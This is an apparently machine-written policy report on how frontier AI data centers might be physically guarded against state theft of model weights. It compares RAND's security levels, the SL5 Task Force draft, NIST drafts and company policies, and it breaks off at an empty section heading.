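# Protective force levels proposed for facilities holding frontier model weights

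## Model weights, their likely thieves, and what a protective force does

A protective force is an organized group of guards, armed and trained to stop an attack on a site. Governments post such forces at places like nuclear weapons plants. Since 2024 there have been several proposals to guard some AI data centers much more heavily. These are the buildings full of specialized chips where companies train and run their models. The concern is that foreign states might steal the weights of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

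### Why a copy of the weights is worth stealing

A developer begins with an architecture, the fixed plan of calculations that turns an input into an output, and fills it with arbitrary numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs are good. The trained weights are therefore the product of everything the developer spent on chips, data and research. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND that set the vocabulary for this subject, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

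A thief avoids the cost of developing the model. According to RAND, someone who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is a far smaller secret than the weights, has to be known to more people, and may be possible to work out from the weights. In 2024, RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

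Whoever runs a stolen copy also escapes the developer's supervision. Customers normally reach a frontier model through the developer's service, where the developer can refuse a request, log it or close the account. Thiergart (2025), a co-lead of the cross-industry SL5 Task Force, warned in the conference talk *Security* that a thief can also remove the model's safety training.

The techniques and know-how behind a model are also worth stealing, and may be more valuable than its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. A stolen weight file gives its holder a working capability at once, while a stolen technique helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but can also improve every later model. A fence around a data center can help protect weights because they are a definite object in a definite place,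 but it does little for techniques, which are also in documents, conversations and people's heads.

Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. RAND observes that securing particular copies is then pointless, so the proposals for heavy guarding concern only models that developers keep closed.

### How large the file is, and where copies sit

Developers of closed models rarely disclose their size, but a published model gives a fair idea of it. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and its model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters (individual weights). According to NVIDIA, Kimi K3 uses a format called MXFP4, which stores each weight in about four bits, or half a byte. At that precision, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, plus a little overhead. At sixteen bits per weight, a common precision in training, they would take up 5.6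 terabytes.

That size helps a defender who watches the network. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, 1.4 terabytes takes about three hours to send. If the defender physically limits the connection to one megabit per second, the same transfer takes about 130 days, and somebody has a decent chance of noticing. Size helps much less against a person standing in the building, since a few terabytes fit on a drive that fits in a pocket. (Whether that drive would hold anything readable depends on encryption, which is a separate matter.)

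Nor is there one file in one vault. RAND lists five settings in which a developer has to protect a model:

- the training run itself
- research on the trained model, such as further training for special purposes
- internal use by the developer's own staff
- the public service that customers reach over the internet
- installations that another organization runs on its own premises

A large data center holds many copies of a model's weights, some whole, some in pieces, and some weeks out of date. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how chips hold weights in their own fast memory while they train or run a model. Hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly, so training jobs also save frequent checkpoints, which are snapshots that let the work resume after a fault. Ordinary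 backups add more copies. Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected companies to pull them back into data centers.

The Task Force's later draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), would shrink this spread by confining every system with direct access to the weights to isolated enclaves, each inside a single facility. That still covers many systems: those used to train, run and fine-tune the model, and those used to research its internal workings. Because a protective force guards a single location, a company that serves its best model from a dozen buildings needs either a dozen forces or a way to keep usable weights out of eleven of the buildings.

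### The attackers and the five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by which of those attackers a system should withstand. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce both scales, which the table summarizes.

| Level | Attacker at this operational capacity | System at the matching security level |
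|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 can likely stop amateurs |
| 2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic professionals |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates or insiders |
| 4 | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4 can likely stop most standard operations of leading state agencies |
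| 5 | About 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 can plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations of the most capable states |

An insider here is a person with legitimate access who steals, sabotages or helps an attacker. Only OC4 and OC5 describe states, and OC5 operations are larger. RAND estimates that the leading nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas OC5 covers the few operations that such a nation cares about most. The budgets understate a state's resources because they leave out the tools, access and legal cover it already has.

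The teams at OC4 and OC5 include hackers and people with experience in recruiting human sources and in physical operations, although RAND speaks of "cyber-capable institutions". RAND's list of 38 ways to get at weights has a category for physical access, which ranges from planting a small device to an armed break-in and, at the extreme, a military takeover. Most of RAND's analysis of states, however, assumes that the thief wants to stay unnoticed, so an open assault is not the main case.

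IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* names China and Russia as likely to find these sites tempting targets for sabotage as well as theft. Thiergart added in 2025 that other capable nations would have their own motives, and that sabotage becomes more attractive once two rivals are nearly level. Sabotage is also easier than theft in one respect, because a saboteur can wreck machines without reading anything off them.

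The wording for SL5 is deliberately weaker than for the other levels. RAND's experts disagreed widely, with some thinking that the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that a builder could now use proven technology to make an SL5 facility that only runs finished models, provided that its users accept limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. In May 2025 Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3.

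### Three jobs that people call guarding

Staff control entry by checking badges, logging visitors and escorting anyone who may not go alone. Hardware can help. Thiergart and colleagues, for example, call for a vestibule with interlocking doors at every entrance to the hardened area, so that nobody can slip in behind an authorized person. These measures catch impostors and hinder dishonest employees, but they are not meant to stop armed attackers.

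Checking alarms means going to see why a sensor tripped. The cause is usually a fault or a propped-open door, which one or two people with a radio can deal with. US rules for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence require someone to arrive within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the material is stored, and Thiergart and colleagues apply the same limits to AI sites. The limits don't address what that person could do against six armed intruders.

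Guards who respond well to alarms may still be unable to stop an armed attack, which is the job of a protective force. That job requires enough people on shift at all hours, weapons, legal authority to use them, a plan for the particular building, and practice. The US Department of Energy is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons plants. Its *Protective Force Assessment Guide* (2016) includes a performance test for responding to and assessing alarms, and also provides for force-on-force exercises, which are mock battles in which a team plays the attackers.

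A company can therefore have guards at every door around the clock and still lack a protective force. A proposal for "more guards" could mean any of these jobs, and their costs differ greatly.

### Detection, delay and response

Engineers who protect nuclear sites have a standard way to assess whether guards would help. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *M5-A* (2025), a training module on research reactors, defines a physical protection system as a set of measures that together prevent someone from completing a malicious act. The system has three functions: detection, delay and response. Detection includes both the sensors and the judgment that an alarm is real. Delay is the time an intruder needs to get past fences, walls, doors and locked cabinets. Response requires people to reach the intruder in time and then defeat them.

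These functions only work as a chain. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, calls a response timely if it is quick enough to stop an adversary after detection, given the obstacles still in the way. As an inequality:

time the intruder still needs after detection > time to assess the alarm + time for responders to arrive

Suppose an intruder needs eight minutes to get from the fence to the machines and finish the job, while guards need one minute to confirm an alarm and five to arrive. If a sensor on the fence raises the alarm, the guards have two minutes to spare. If the first sensor is on an inner door, with only three minutes of the intruder's work left, the same guards arrive three minutes too late. Walls that the intruder passes before the alarm give the guards no extra time, which is why the National Nuclear Security Administration's *M5-C* (2025), a companion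 module, makes delay after detection a design principle. Sandia accordingly recommends placing detection toward the perimeter and delay close to the target.

The scheme carries over to weights, but the response has to come before a usable copy leaves the facility. A thief has to carry nuclear material away, so guards who arrive late may still catch the thief at the gate or recover the material afterward. Once a copy of the weights has left, over a network or on a drive, the thief can duplicate it at will, and recovering the drive may leave other copies in the thief's hands.

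Guards might also deter attackers from coming at all. Oak Ridge National Laboratory treats deterring attackers and defeating them as separate strategies. It is wary of relying on deterrence, which is hard to measure and will not work on some adversaries, and recommends designing the protection of critical assets to defeat an attack. Someone deterred from raiding a facility for model weights might also try to steal them by hacking instead.

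It remains unclear how much force should guard these buildings, who should supply it (the company, a contractor, the police or the military), and whether it would make the theft of weights less likely. Official guidance is still incomplete, since the NIST draft covers the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter and the building to a separate effort. RAND warns that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. A facility with guards is still exposed to remote hackers, for example, and one with a perfectly isolated network is still exposed to people who break in. That warning does not settle these questions either.

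## What RAND's five security levels ask of guards

RAND lists the measures it considers the minimum for meeting each security level's goal. Each list has a line or two on guards, among dozens of entries on things like passwords, software updates and encryption. The lists are cumulative, so a site at SL4 also needs everything from SL1 to SL3. RAND intends them as a rough guide for security teams, not as a full standard or a basis for audits.

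### SL1 to SL3: locks, checkpoints and searches

At SL1, a developer doesn't need its own guards. RAND expects the weights to be stored mainly with ordinary cloud providers, whose data centers already have guards and other measures to keep strangers away from the servers. SL1 also allows copies elsewhere, and RAND doesn't ask for guards around those.

At SL2, the developer must keep every copy of the weights on a server rather than a laptop. The data centers must have guards, admit only authorized people, and restrict and log visits. RAND says any standard cloud provider meets the guarding requirement, so a developer moving from SL1 to SL2 may not need extra guards at its data centers. It does need guards, cameras and alarms at its offices, though the landlord can supply them.

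SL3 requires every path from a public space to the machines to pass at least two locked entryways or staffed checkpoints at all hours. RAND describes such a data center as "guarded or locked", so a lock can replace a guard at any door. Someone also has to search the premises for intruders frequently (RAND suggests hourly) and for unauthorized devices routinely (RAND suggests monthly). The developer must run this security itself or hire a high-end security firm, rather than rely on the building's owner. It must also have testers try to get in.

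An hourly search is useful for finding someone hiding in the building but is a poor way to catch a quick intruder. If the search reaches a room at the same minute of every hour, an intruder who needs eight minutes there and doesn't know the timetable has an 8/60 chance, or about 13%, of being in the room at that moment. If the intruder knows the timetable, the chance is zero. The two locked doors matter much more than the search against anyone that fast.

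The searches for devices are meant to find anything an intruder has left behind. RAND points out that encryption alone won't protect a machine that an attacker has physically reached, because a planted device can record a password or key the next time a legitimate user logs in. In one of its examples, attackers posed as overnight janitors at a London bank and fitted keystroke recorders to the computers, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

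### SL4 and SL5: guards on every route, then armed guards

At SL4, RAND requires people and digital systems together to guard every route to the weights at all times, and no longer offers a choice between a guard and a lock. One or two people must not be able to get in without further approval. Read literally, this rule covers the guards too, so a night guard must not be able to open the last door alone. Staff must record every entry on paper and electronically, and nobody may bring a phone or laptop near the machines.

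At SL4, RAND also wants tougher testing, with a red team (a group that plays the attackers) testing the physical security around the weights. The outside testers should have a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. RAND does not say whether they should stage an armed attack.

The number of guards required depends on what they protect. RAND's term "protected setup" can mean a single machine or a whole data center. A single machine might sit in a room with one door, whereas a data center has staff entrances, loading docks and a roof to guard. RAND also doubts that a standard cloud service can provide the isolation SL4 needs, although a more specialized one might. SL4 is therefore probably the level at which a developer can no longer rely on its cloud provider's existing guards.

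RAND first mentions weapons at SL5, where it calls for "multiple armed guards and digital security systems at all times." Nobody may work with the system alone, even with full authorization. Inspectors check every device in the isolated network, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables. Senior officials and anyone who handles sensitive material also get bodyguards or similar protection off site, to make them harder to threaten or extort.

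At SL5, any system that holds the weights or can reach them needs protection equivalent to what the US government requires for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information (TS/SCI), which covers its most closely held intelligence. RAND refers developers to the technical specifications under ICD 705, the directive on how agencies build, alarm and accredit rooms for such material (SCIFs). Developers don't need government accreditation for their sites, but RAND advises them to ask the relevant agencies for the full requirements.

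### What the wording leaves open

The only number RAND gives for guards at any level is "multiple", which two guards would satisfy. It also doesn't say what weapons they should carry, how they should train, when they may shoot, who commands them, or whether they should be company employees, contractors or police. RAND is clearer about hours. From SL4 upward, people have to guard every route around the clock, while at SL3 locked doors can take their place.

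RAND's lists are vaguer about guards than about other measures. For example, RAND limits the data that may leave an SL5 isolated network to 50 gigabytes a month and asks for a security team of about 100 people at SL4. That team is probably not a guard force, because RAND describes its members as people who can find unknown software flaws and have experience with state hackers.

RAND addresses response times only by referring to ICD 705. A developer that follows ICD 705 would have to answer alarms within 5 or 15 minutes. RAND itself does not say that responders must arrive before the intruder finishes. Two armed guards at a front desk would comply with RAND's text as written even if they needed ten minutes to reach the machines.

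It is also unclear how guards fit into RAND's idea of independent layers. A site needs two such layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and each should remain secure even if an attacker has completely undermined all the others. Guards with their own keys, radios and alarms might meet that standard, but guards who rely on the company's cameras and electronic locks wouldn't, since someone who took over those systems could cut off the guards' view or lock them out.

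The lists up to SL4 mostly describe entry control, along with searches and some testing. SL5 adds weapons but omits most of what armed people need to function as a protective force.

### The rule that assigns defenses to levels

RAND scored each of the 38 attacks it lists from 1 to 5 for each group of attackers. The score represents the chance that a single operation succeeds. A 1 means up to 20%, a 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%.

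RAND then uses the scores to help decide which security level a defense belongs to. A measure against a particular attack is first included at the lowest level whose matching attacker scores above 1 for that attack. If OC1, OC2 and OC3 all score 1 and OC4 scores 2, the measure is first included at SL4. In effect, RAND disregards an attack at a given level unless the matching attacker has a better than one-in-five chance of succeeding.

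The table gives the scores for all seven attacks that involve physical access. The last column applies the rule to them. RAND does not publish such a column, so this one is an inference from its method.

| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defense starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a rigged device, such as a USB stick, for staff to find | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | SL1 |
| Getting to a sensitive machine in person | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | SL3 |
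| Getting to a device elsewhere, such as in an employee's home | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Defeating electronic locks, cameras or alarms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Breaking into tamper-resistant hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

So defense against an armed break-in should start at SL4, and defense against a military takeover at SL5. Only states have a serious chance of carrying out the attacks in the last four rows. RAND counts eight such attacks among the 38, although its table shows nine.

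### Where the rule and the lists disagree

Some of the measures fit the rule well. People who try to reach a machine in person become a serious threat at OC3, and at SL3 RAND introduces two barriers on every path. Attackers who can defeat locks and cameras become a serious threat at OC4, and at SL4 RAND wants people as well as digital systems on every path. Using both makes sense because a guard can notice an intruder whom a hacked camera doesn't show. RAND cites a case in which activists accessed live feeds from a security company's cameras at many sites.

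Other measures don't fit the rule. Planted devices score 2 even for amateurs, but searches for them begin only at SL3. Training against plugging in stray devices begins at SL2. RAND says the rule was only a starting point. It also considered how measures work together and how much overlap a site needs, and it adjusted the lists over several rounds of expert comments.

By the rule, SL4 should include some defense against an armed break-in, but the SL4 list doesn't call for anyone to be armed. Perhaps RAND thinks that barriers and unarmed guards are enough at a level meant to stop only "most" standard state operations. Or perhaps it wrote the SL4 measures with quieter intruders in mind. The second explanation seems likelier to me because, at OC4, defeating the locks and cameras scores a 3 and an armed break-in scores a 2.

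RAND's definition of an armed break-in also covers more than raids. It includes trained agents who may use violence or drug the guards, and who may be trying to stay unnoticed. A single guard is a weak defense against such agents because they only have to overcome one person before anyone can raise the alarm. Even unarmed guards would be a better defense if they worked in pairs and checked in regularly with someone off-site. The SL4 list doesn't require this, though the rule against one or two people getting in without further approval encourages it.

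The mismatch is larger for a military takeover. The rule assigns defense against one to SL5, but no measure on the SL5 list would hold off soldiers prepared to fight their way in. This is likely because RAND covers what AI companies can do themselves and leaves out government action, though it notes that SL5 will probably require help from the national security community.

### What the scores measure

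RAND's experts gave an armed break-in at OC5 a 60–80% chance of success. RAND told them to assume that the target was an average technology company with only SL1 security, except when an attack was aimed at a specific defense, such as tamper-resistant hardware. In those cases, they assumed that the defense was present. An armed break-in isn't aimed at one particular device, so the score presumably applies to an SL1 site with a cloud provider's ordinary guards. If so, it doesn't measure how far armed guards would reduce the attacker's chances.

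An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even if more steps remain. Armed intruders who reached a server and planted a device that would help them steal the weights later would count as successful, even though they left without the weights.

The scores also combine ability with willingness. RAND asked how likely it was that the weakness existed, that the attacker could exploit it, and that the attacker would do so despite the costs and risks if stealing the weights required it. The distinction matters most for a military takeover. RAND says this would not be too difficult for a state, which has people trained for much harder targets, but would be enormously costly and would probably bring serious retaliation. The low score therefore seems to reflect unwillingness more than inability.

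If, for example, soldiers would succeed in nine out of ten attempts, an overall chance of 20–40% would mean that the state was willing to try in about 22–44% of the cases where it needed to. If the weights became valuable enough to double that willingness, the overall chance would also double, even with the same soldiers and the same building. RAND scored feasibility as of 2024, and suggests that foreign militaries might attack frontier models if the models become strategically important.

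Each score also applies to a single operation. If each attempt has a 20–40% chance of success, three independent attempts have a 49–78% chance of at least one success. This calculation fits quiet attacks better than armed ones, because a company would very likely change its security after surviving a raid.

### How solid the scores are

A small change in the experts' judgment can move a defense by a whole level. If they had given OC3 attackers a 25% chance of an armed break-in, the score would have been 2 and the defense would have started at SL3. The one real armed break-in that RAND describes gives some reason to think they might have. Thieves incapacitated the guard at a Chicago data center and stole server equipment. It was the site's fourth break-in in two years, and nothing in the account suggests that a state was involved. The thieves took hardware and not model weights, so the case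 doesn't contradict the score, but it does show that ordinary criminals can get past a data center's guard.

RAND's examples of takeovers involve armies. On the day of Myanmar's 2021 coup, soldiers entered data centers across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. These soldiers belonged to the country's own military, whereas RAND's analysis mostly concerns foreign states. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic targets.

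The scores are expert opinion. RAND lists 32 interviewees (31 in its conclusion): six government national security staff who specialize in information security, six prominent people from the information security industry, 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. None of these groups specializes in guarding buildings, although some members may have known the subject.

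The experts gave estimates, commented on drafts of the scores and debated them in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the attacks. RAND discarded opinions that real cases contradicted and chose a rough center of the rest, which it says is not a mathematical average. Opinions on physical access varied widely, and the experts agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about weaker attackers. The scores that matter most for armed guards are those for physical access by OC4 and OC5.

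The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but at SL4 and SL5 they disagreed about what a site needs at all. The additional guards are unnecessary if the experts who thought SL3 sufficient against every attacker are right, and insufficient if those who thought nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation are right. RAND found the most controversy over measures that would do a lot of harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. That probably applies more to the ban on working alone than to armed guards at the door, who cost money but hardly slow anyone's research.

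The experts also found it easier to agree on which measures belonged on a list than on which ones contributed most to security. The lists therefore don't show whether a developer should spend its next million dollars on guards or on something else.

Later RAND work by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues builds on the 2024 levels for weights and still includes armed break-ins and military takeovers among the attacks to consider. For techniques and know-how, its fourth level adds perimeter intrusion sensors, which the 2024 lists for weights do not mention by name. It also requires two or more people to be involved in access to the most sensitive material.

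## What later standards and company policies ask of guards

RAND meant its 2024 lists as a rough guide, so a company that wants to build a heavily guarded site needs more exact instructions. The most detailed so far are in the SL5 Standard, which the SL5 Task Force released as a draft in March 2026. The draft has fairly precise requirements for walls, doors and radio shielding, but none for a guard force.

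### Who wrote the SL5 Standard and why

The Task Force is part of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit. Thiergart leads the Task Force with Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive. It started in March 2025, and that May Thiergart described it as a group of around 40 people from across the industry. By the time of the draft, its technical side alone had about 100 people, including security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data center operators. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, published by the institute, lists working groups on machine, network, software, supply chain and personnel security. None covers physical security, which may be one reason the draft takes its building rules from the government's existing rules for SCIFs.

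The Task Force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It doesn't expect them to run at SL5 today. Version 0.1 therefore covers only what takes years to arrange, such as constructing buildings, getting security features into chips and setting up a staff vetting program. Thiergart and colleagues say SL5 needs many other controls, including most in existing high-security baselines. They plan to map the draft to US government baselines in later versions.

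The draft is meant for a company close to automating its own AI research. At that stage, according to the draft, a frontier model is worth more for research inside the company than for serving customers. The draft puts such models on a network with no outside connections. This could also make guarding easier, because a company can probably use a model internally from fewer buildings than it would need to serve the public. The network can still span several sites, since the draft allows remote offices, such as one in San Francisco, if they meet the same physical requirements as the data centers. It is much easier to put a fence and patrols around a data center on open land than around two floors of an office tower.

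Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker at OC5, the top of RAND's scale, whose methods include physical intrusion. They want to keep the protected systems running and unaltered as well as keep their contents secret, so the draft also covers sabotage.

### Red Zones, escorts and emissions

The draft requires every machine with network access to protected information to be in a Red Zone, a hardened area that follows an "applicable subset" of ICD 705. The subset depends on whether a company is mainly worried about the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also about sabotage, the theft of research ideas and AI models that act on their own. The draft doesn't list which rules apply to which threat, so two companies could both follow it and end up with quite different buildings.

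A Red Zone has continuous walls, floor and ceiling, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. It has sensors at every entry point and motion detectors inside. Farther out, a company may add a fence, controls at the building's entrance and restricted areas around the zone. These outer layers are meant to help someone notice an intruder before they reach the Red Zone, which would give guards more time. But the draft offers them as examples, so a company could leave out the fence.

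Only three of the draft's 43 controls come from NIST's family of physical controls. One allows only staff in the strictest vetting tier to enter a Red Zone without an escort, and requires two authorized people to be present at all times. Another covers the vestibules at entrances and exits, which also need multi-factor authentication and sensors to detect tailgating. The third covers emissions, the faint radio and power-line signals that a spy outside could use to work out what a computer is processing.

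The escort rule has no exception for emergencies, so read literally, it also covers guards responding to an alarm. A company would have to vet its guards to the strictest tier or accept that they must wait for an escort before entering.

The draft's most exact requirements cover emissions. Racks that process the most protected models need 100 decibels of shielding between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion. Cables that carry traffic from these systems out of a Red Zone need hardened, alarmed conduit, even when the traffic is encrypted.

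The company's chief security officer or the site's security manager decides whether a Red Zone meets the rules, whereas the government decides for a SCIF. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether a company's approval of its own site gives meaningful assurance. This seems harder to answer for guards than for walls, because an inspector can measure a wall against a drawing, but a guard force can show what it can do only in exercises. A company that approves its own site also decides how hard those exercises are.

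### The missing guard force

Human guards are mentioned only once in the draft, in a note that Thiergart and colleagues quote from NIST. According to the note, a vestibule's doors can work automatically, or guards can control how many people enter. Elsewhere in the draft, "guard" means a device that filters network traffic. NIST's catalog of controls, which the draft adapts, also includes an optional control for guards at chosen entrances around the clock, but the Task Force did not select it for this version.

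The draft adopts ICD 705's time limits for responding to alarms, but it sets no requirements for who responds, how many people respond, or whether they are armed.

The draft bans cameras and microphones from Red Zones under a control on video conferencing and similar equipment, and it is unclear whether security cameras are exempt. If they aren't, a guard outside has only a motion alarm to rely on and must enter the zone to find out whether an intruder or a loose ceiling panel set it off.

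Appendix A of the draft lists five open questions on physical security. Four concern emissions classes, shared power and cooling, rack shielding, and how far to separate the systems that hold the weights. The other is whether private accreditation means much. None of the five is about guards, so the Task Force hasn't marked their absence as a gap.

The focus on long lead times is a plausible explanation. A company can hire guards faster than it can put up a building or redesign a chip. But a protective force also needs hardened guard posts, clear ground around the walls, and doors that hold until responders arrive, all of which are hard to add to a finished building. The Task Force also wants companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months. If recruiting, vetting, training and legally arming a force takes longer than that, the force is also a long-lead item and belongs in the first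 version.

In its June 4 update, the SL5 Task Force (2026) kept the version number at 0.1 and left the building requirements in its *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* unchanged from March. Thiergart and colleagues had suggested that SL5 might need an updated ICD 705 or special additions for AI sites, and one of them, Luis Cosio, has since begun to present such an addition under the name AI705. The program that NIST (2026) issued for a July workshop lists a talk on AI705, and the talk's title mentions secure work areas and protection against emissions. It is unknown whether AI705 also covers guards.

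The team is also prototyping mock SL5 data centers with frontier AI companies, according to MATS, a research training program. If the mock-ups include real walls and doors, they would be an inexpensive way to time how long an intruder needs to reach the racks.

### NIST's draft and the framework still to come

US government guidance covers the computers but not yet the buildings. In July 2026 Guo and Tomlinson released the draft, SP 800-239, for public comment until September 25. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) developed it jointly, and private companies can choose whether to follow it. A separate effort will cover the site and the building, along with staff, the supply chain and the systems that control power and cooling. The draft's omission of guards is therefore no indication of what NIST will eventually want.

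Guo and Tomlinson expect their work to become part of a security framework for the whole data center, which would be the natural place for guard requirements. Tomlinson, who works at CAISI, was scheduled to speak on an "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework" at the July workshop. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* lists physical and personnel security among the workshop's topics. The program also included a session on construction and physical security, and a facilities discussion group led by staff from the military's supercomputing program. NIST is at least collecting views on physical security, but the program gives only titles, so it is unknown whether CAISI's framework includes guards.

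Several policy groups had called for security standards for AI data centers. IAPS observed that no such standard existed and proposed developing one in phases, beginning with current best practice. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommended adapting a proven baseline until an AI-specific standard exists. The SL5 Task Force's draft, published a month later, largely takes the same approach. On physical security, the Foundation objected that ordinary data center standards rarely require enough protection against emissions. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) focuses more on physical attacks and calls for federal baselines for physical security at AI data centers.

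A federal baseline might matter most for budgets. In a report for the Security Industry Association, a trade group, Dunton (2025) puts physical protection at 5% or less of the cost of building many data centers, and sometimes at less than 1% for major companies that build at scale. Dunton says developers too often cut it late in the design to save money. The security industry gains from larger budgets, though, and even 1% of a $10 billion site is $100 million. Guards are also mostly a running cost, so a company that spends very little on physical protection during construction could spend a lot on guards later, or the reverse.

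### RAND's newer work

RAND has begun to turn at least one of its levels into a standard. The program of the same workshop listed a talk by RAND's Jair Aguirre called "RAND SL3 Standard." The title doesn't show whether the standard requires guards. It may not, since RAND's 2024 list allows locked doors instead of guards at SL3.

RAND's design for highly secure inference data centers, published in August 2026, aims at SL5. It divides the facility into strictly separated parts and passes data through diodes, which let traffic through in only one direction. It also uses formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about how a component behaves, for the most important parts. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. In its summary, RAND includes restricted physical access but does not mention guards.

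The March 2026 slides *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) suggest what restricted access might mean in practice. To work out how to protect an AI data center against a state, Comer and Young started with the losses they wanted to prevent and then cut every step and feature the site could do without. Their design is a custom data center with fixed software, no networking, restricted deliveries and "minimal on-site presence". Comer works at RAND, and the design has enough in common with RAND's that the two are probably related.

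A nearly empty building is easier to guard in some ways. There are few employees for a foreign intelligence service to recruit, and anyone inside who isn't on a short list is an intruder. But there is also hardly anyone to notice that a camera has frozen or a door no longer latches. It is also unclear whether "minimal" presence includes the guards. Guards posted outside the walls would add no insiders to the computing area, but they would take longer to reach an intruder.

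Comer and Young also accept a slow, intermittent service. Its operator could shut the machines down after an unconfirmed alarm, send someone to look, and restart them. A company with millions of customers online would hesitate to do that. A shutdown could make an intruder's few minutes in the building less useful, though it wouldn't stop the intruder.

### What the companies have committed to

The contributors named in the SL5 draft's acknowledgments include the chief information security officer of OpenAI, the deputy chief at Anthropic and a former chief at Google DeepMind. Thiergart and colleagues note that contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft. An employee's contribution also doesn't commit a company to reaching SL5.

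In 2024 Google DeepMind published a safety framework whose first step above ordinary industry practice was "approximately" RAND's level 3. The framework's examples of ordinary practice included multi-factor authentication, basic access controls and red-team tests. They didn't include guards, although Google's data centers had them.

Anthropic's 2024 policy defined its ASL-3 security standard by the attackers it was meant to stop. The standard did not cover state programs that specifically target Anthropic, or about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks from unknown software flaws. RAND's SL3 is therefore the closest match, though the two scales don't correspond exactly.

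Both companies have since revised their policies, so the 2024 texts don't show what they commit to now or how they guard their sites. It is unclear whether OpenAI aims for any particular RAND level.

Outside estimates of actual practice are also around SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart put it between SL2 and SL3. A later commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so that estimate may be too high. Even at SL3, companies would be two levels below the one that calls for armed guards.

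Commitments are also more credible when someone outside the company can check them. In separate work on compliance, RAND describes four possible arrangements. The government could enforce standards on high-risk developers, or it could authorize developers for federal use. An industry consortium could certify companies that comply. Companies could also continue to regulate themselves, with more technical help and intelligence from the government. Federal authorization might be the easiest way to introduce a guard requirement, because an agency could make guards a condition of buying a company's services without a law covering every developer.

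### The documents compared

In this table, "silent" means the text has no such requirement. "Unknown" means a title, a summary or an outdated policy isn't enough to tell whether there is one.

| Document | Status | Attacker assumed | Guards | Arms | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL5 list | Report, 2024 | OC5 | Around the clock | Yes | Only through ICD 705 |
| SL5 Standard 0.1 | Draft, March 2026, updated in June | OC5 | Silent | Silent | 5 or 15 minutes |
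| NIST SP 800-239 | Draft, July 2026 | Various threats to computing systems | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| CAISI standards framework | Workshop talk, July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| RAND SL3 Standard | Workshop talk, July 2026 | Presumably OC3 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| RAND inference data center design | Report, August 2026 | OC5 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
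| Google DeepMind framework | 2024 version, since revised | About OC3 at its first step | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic policy (ASL-3) | 2024 version, since revised | Excludes states that target the company | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI policy | Current terms unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

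## What a raid or covert entry could achieve at an AI data center

Most of these documents leave open whether a data center needs armed guards. That depends partly on what intruders could do once inside. They might carry off stored weights, capture encryption keys or the contents of running machines, plant a device for later use, or wreck equipment. Armed guards are much more useful against some of these than others.

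### Carrying off stored weights

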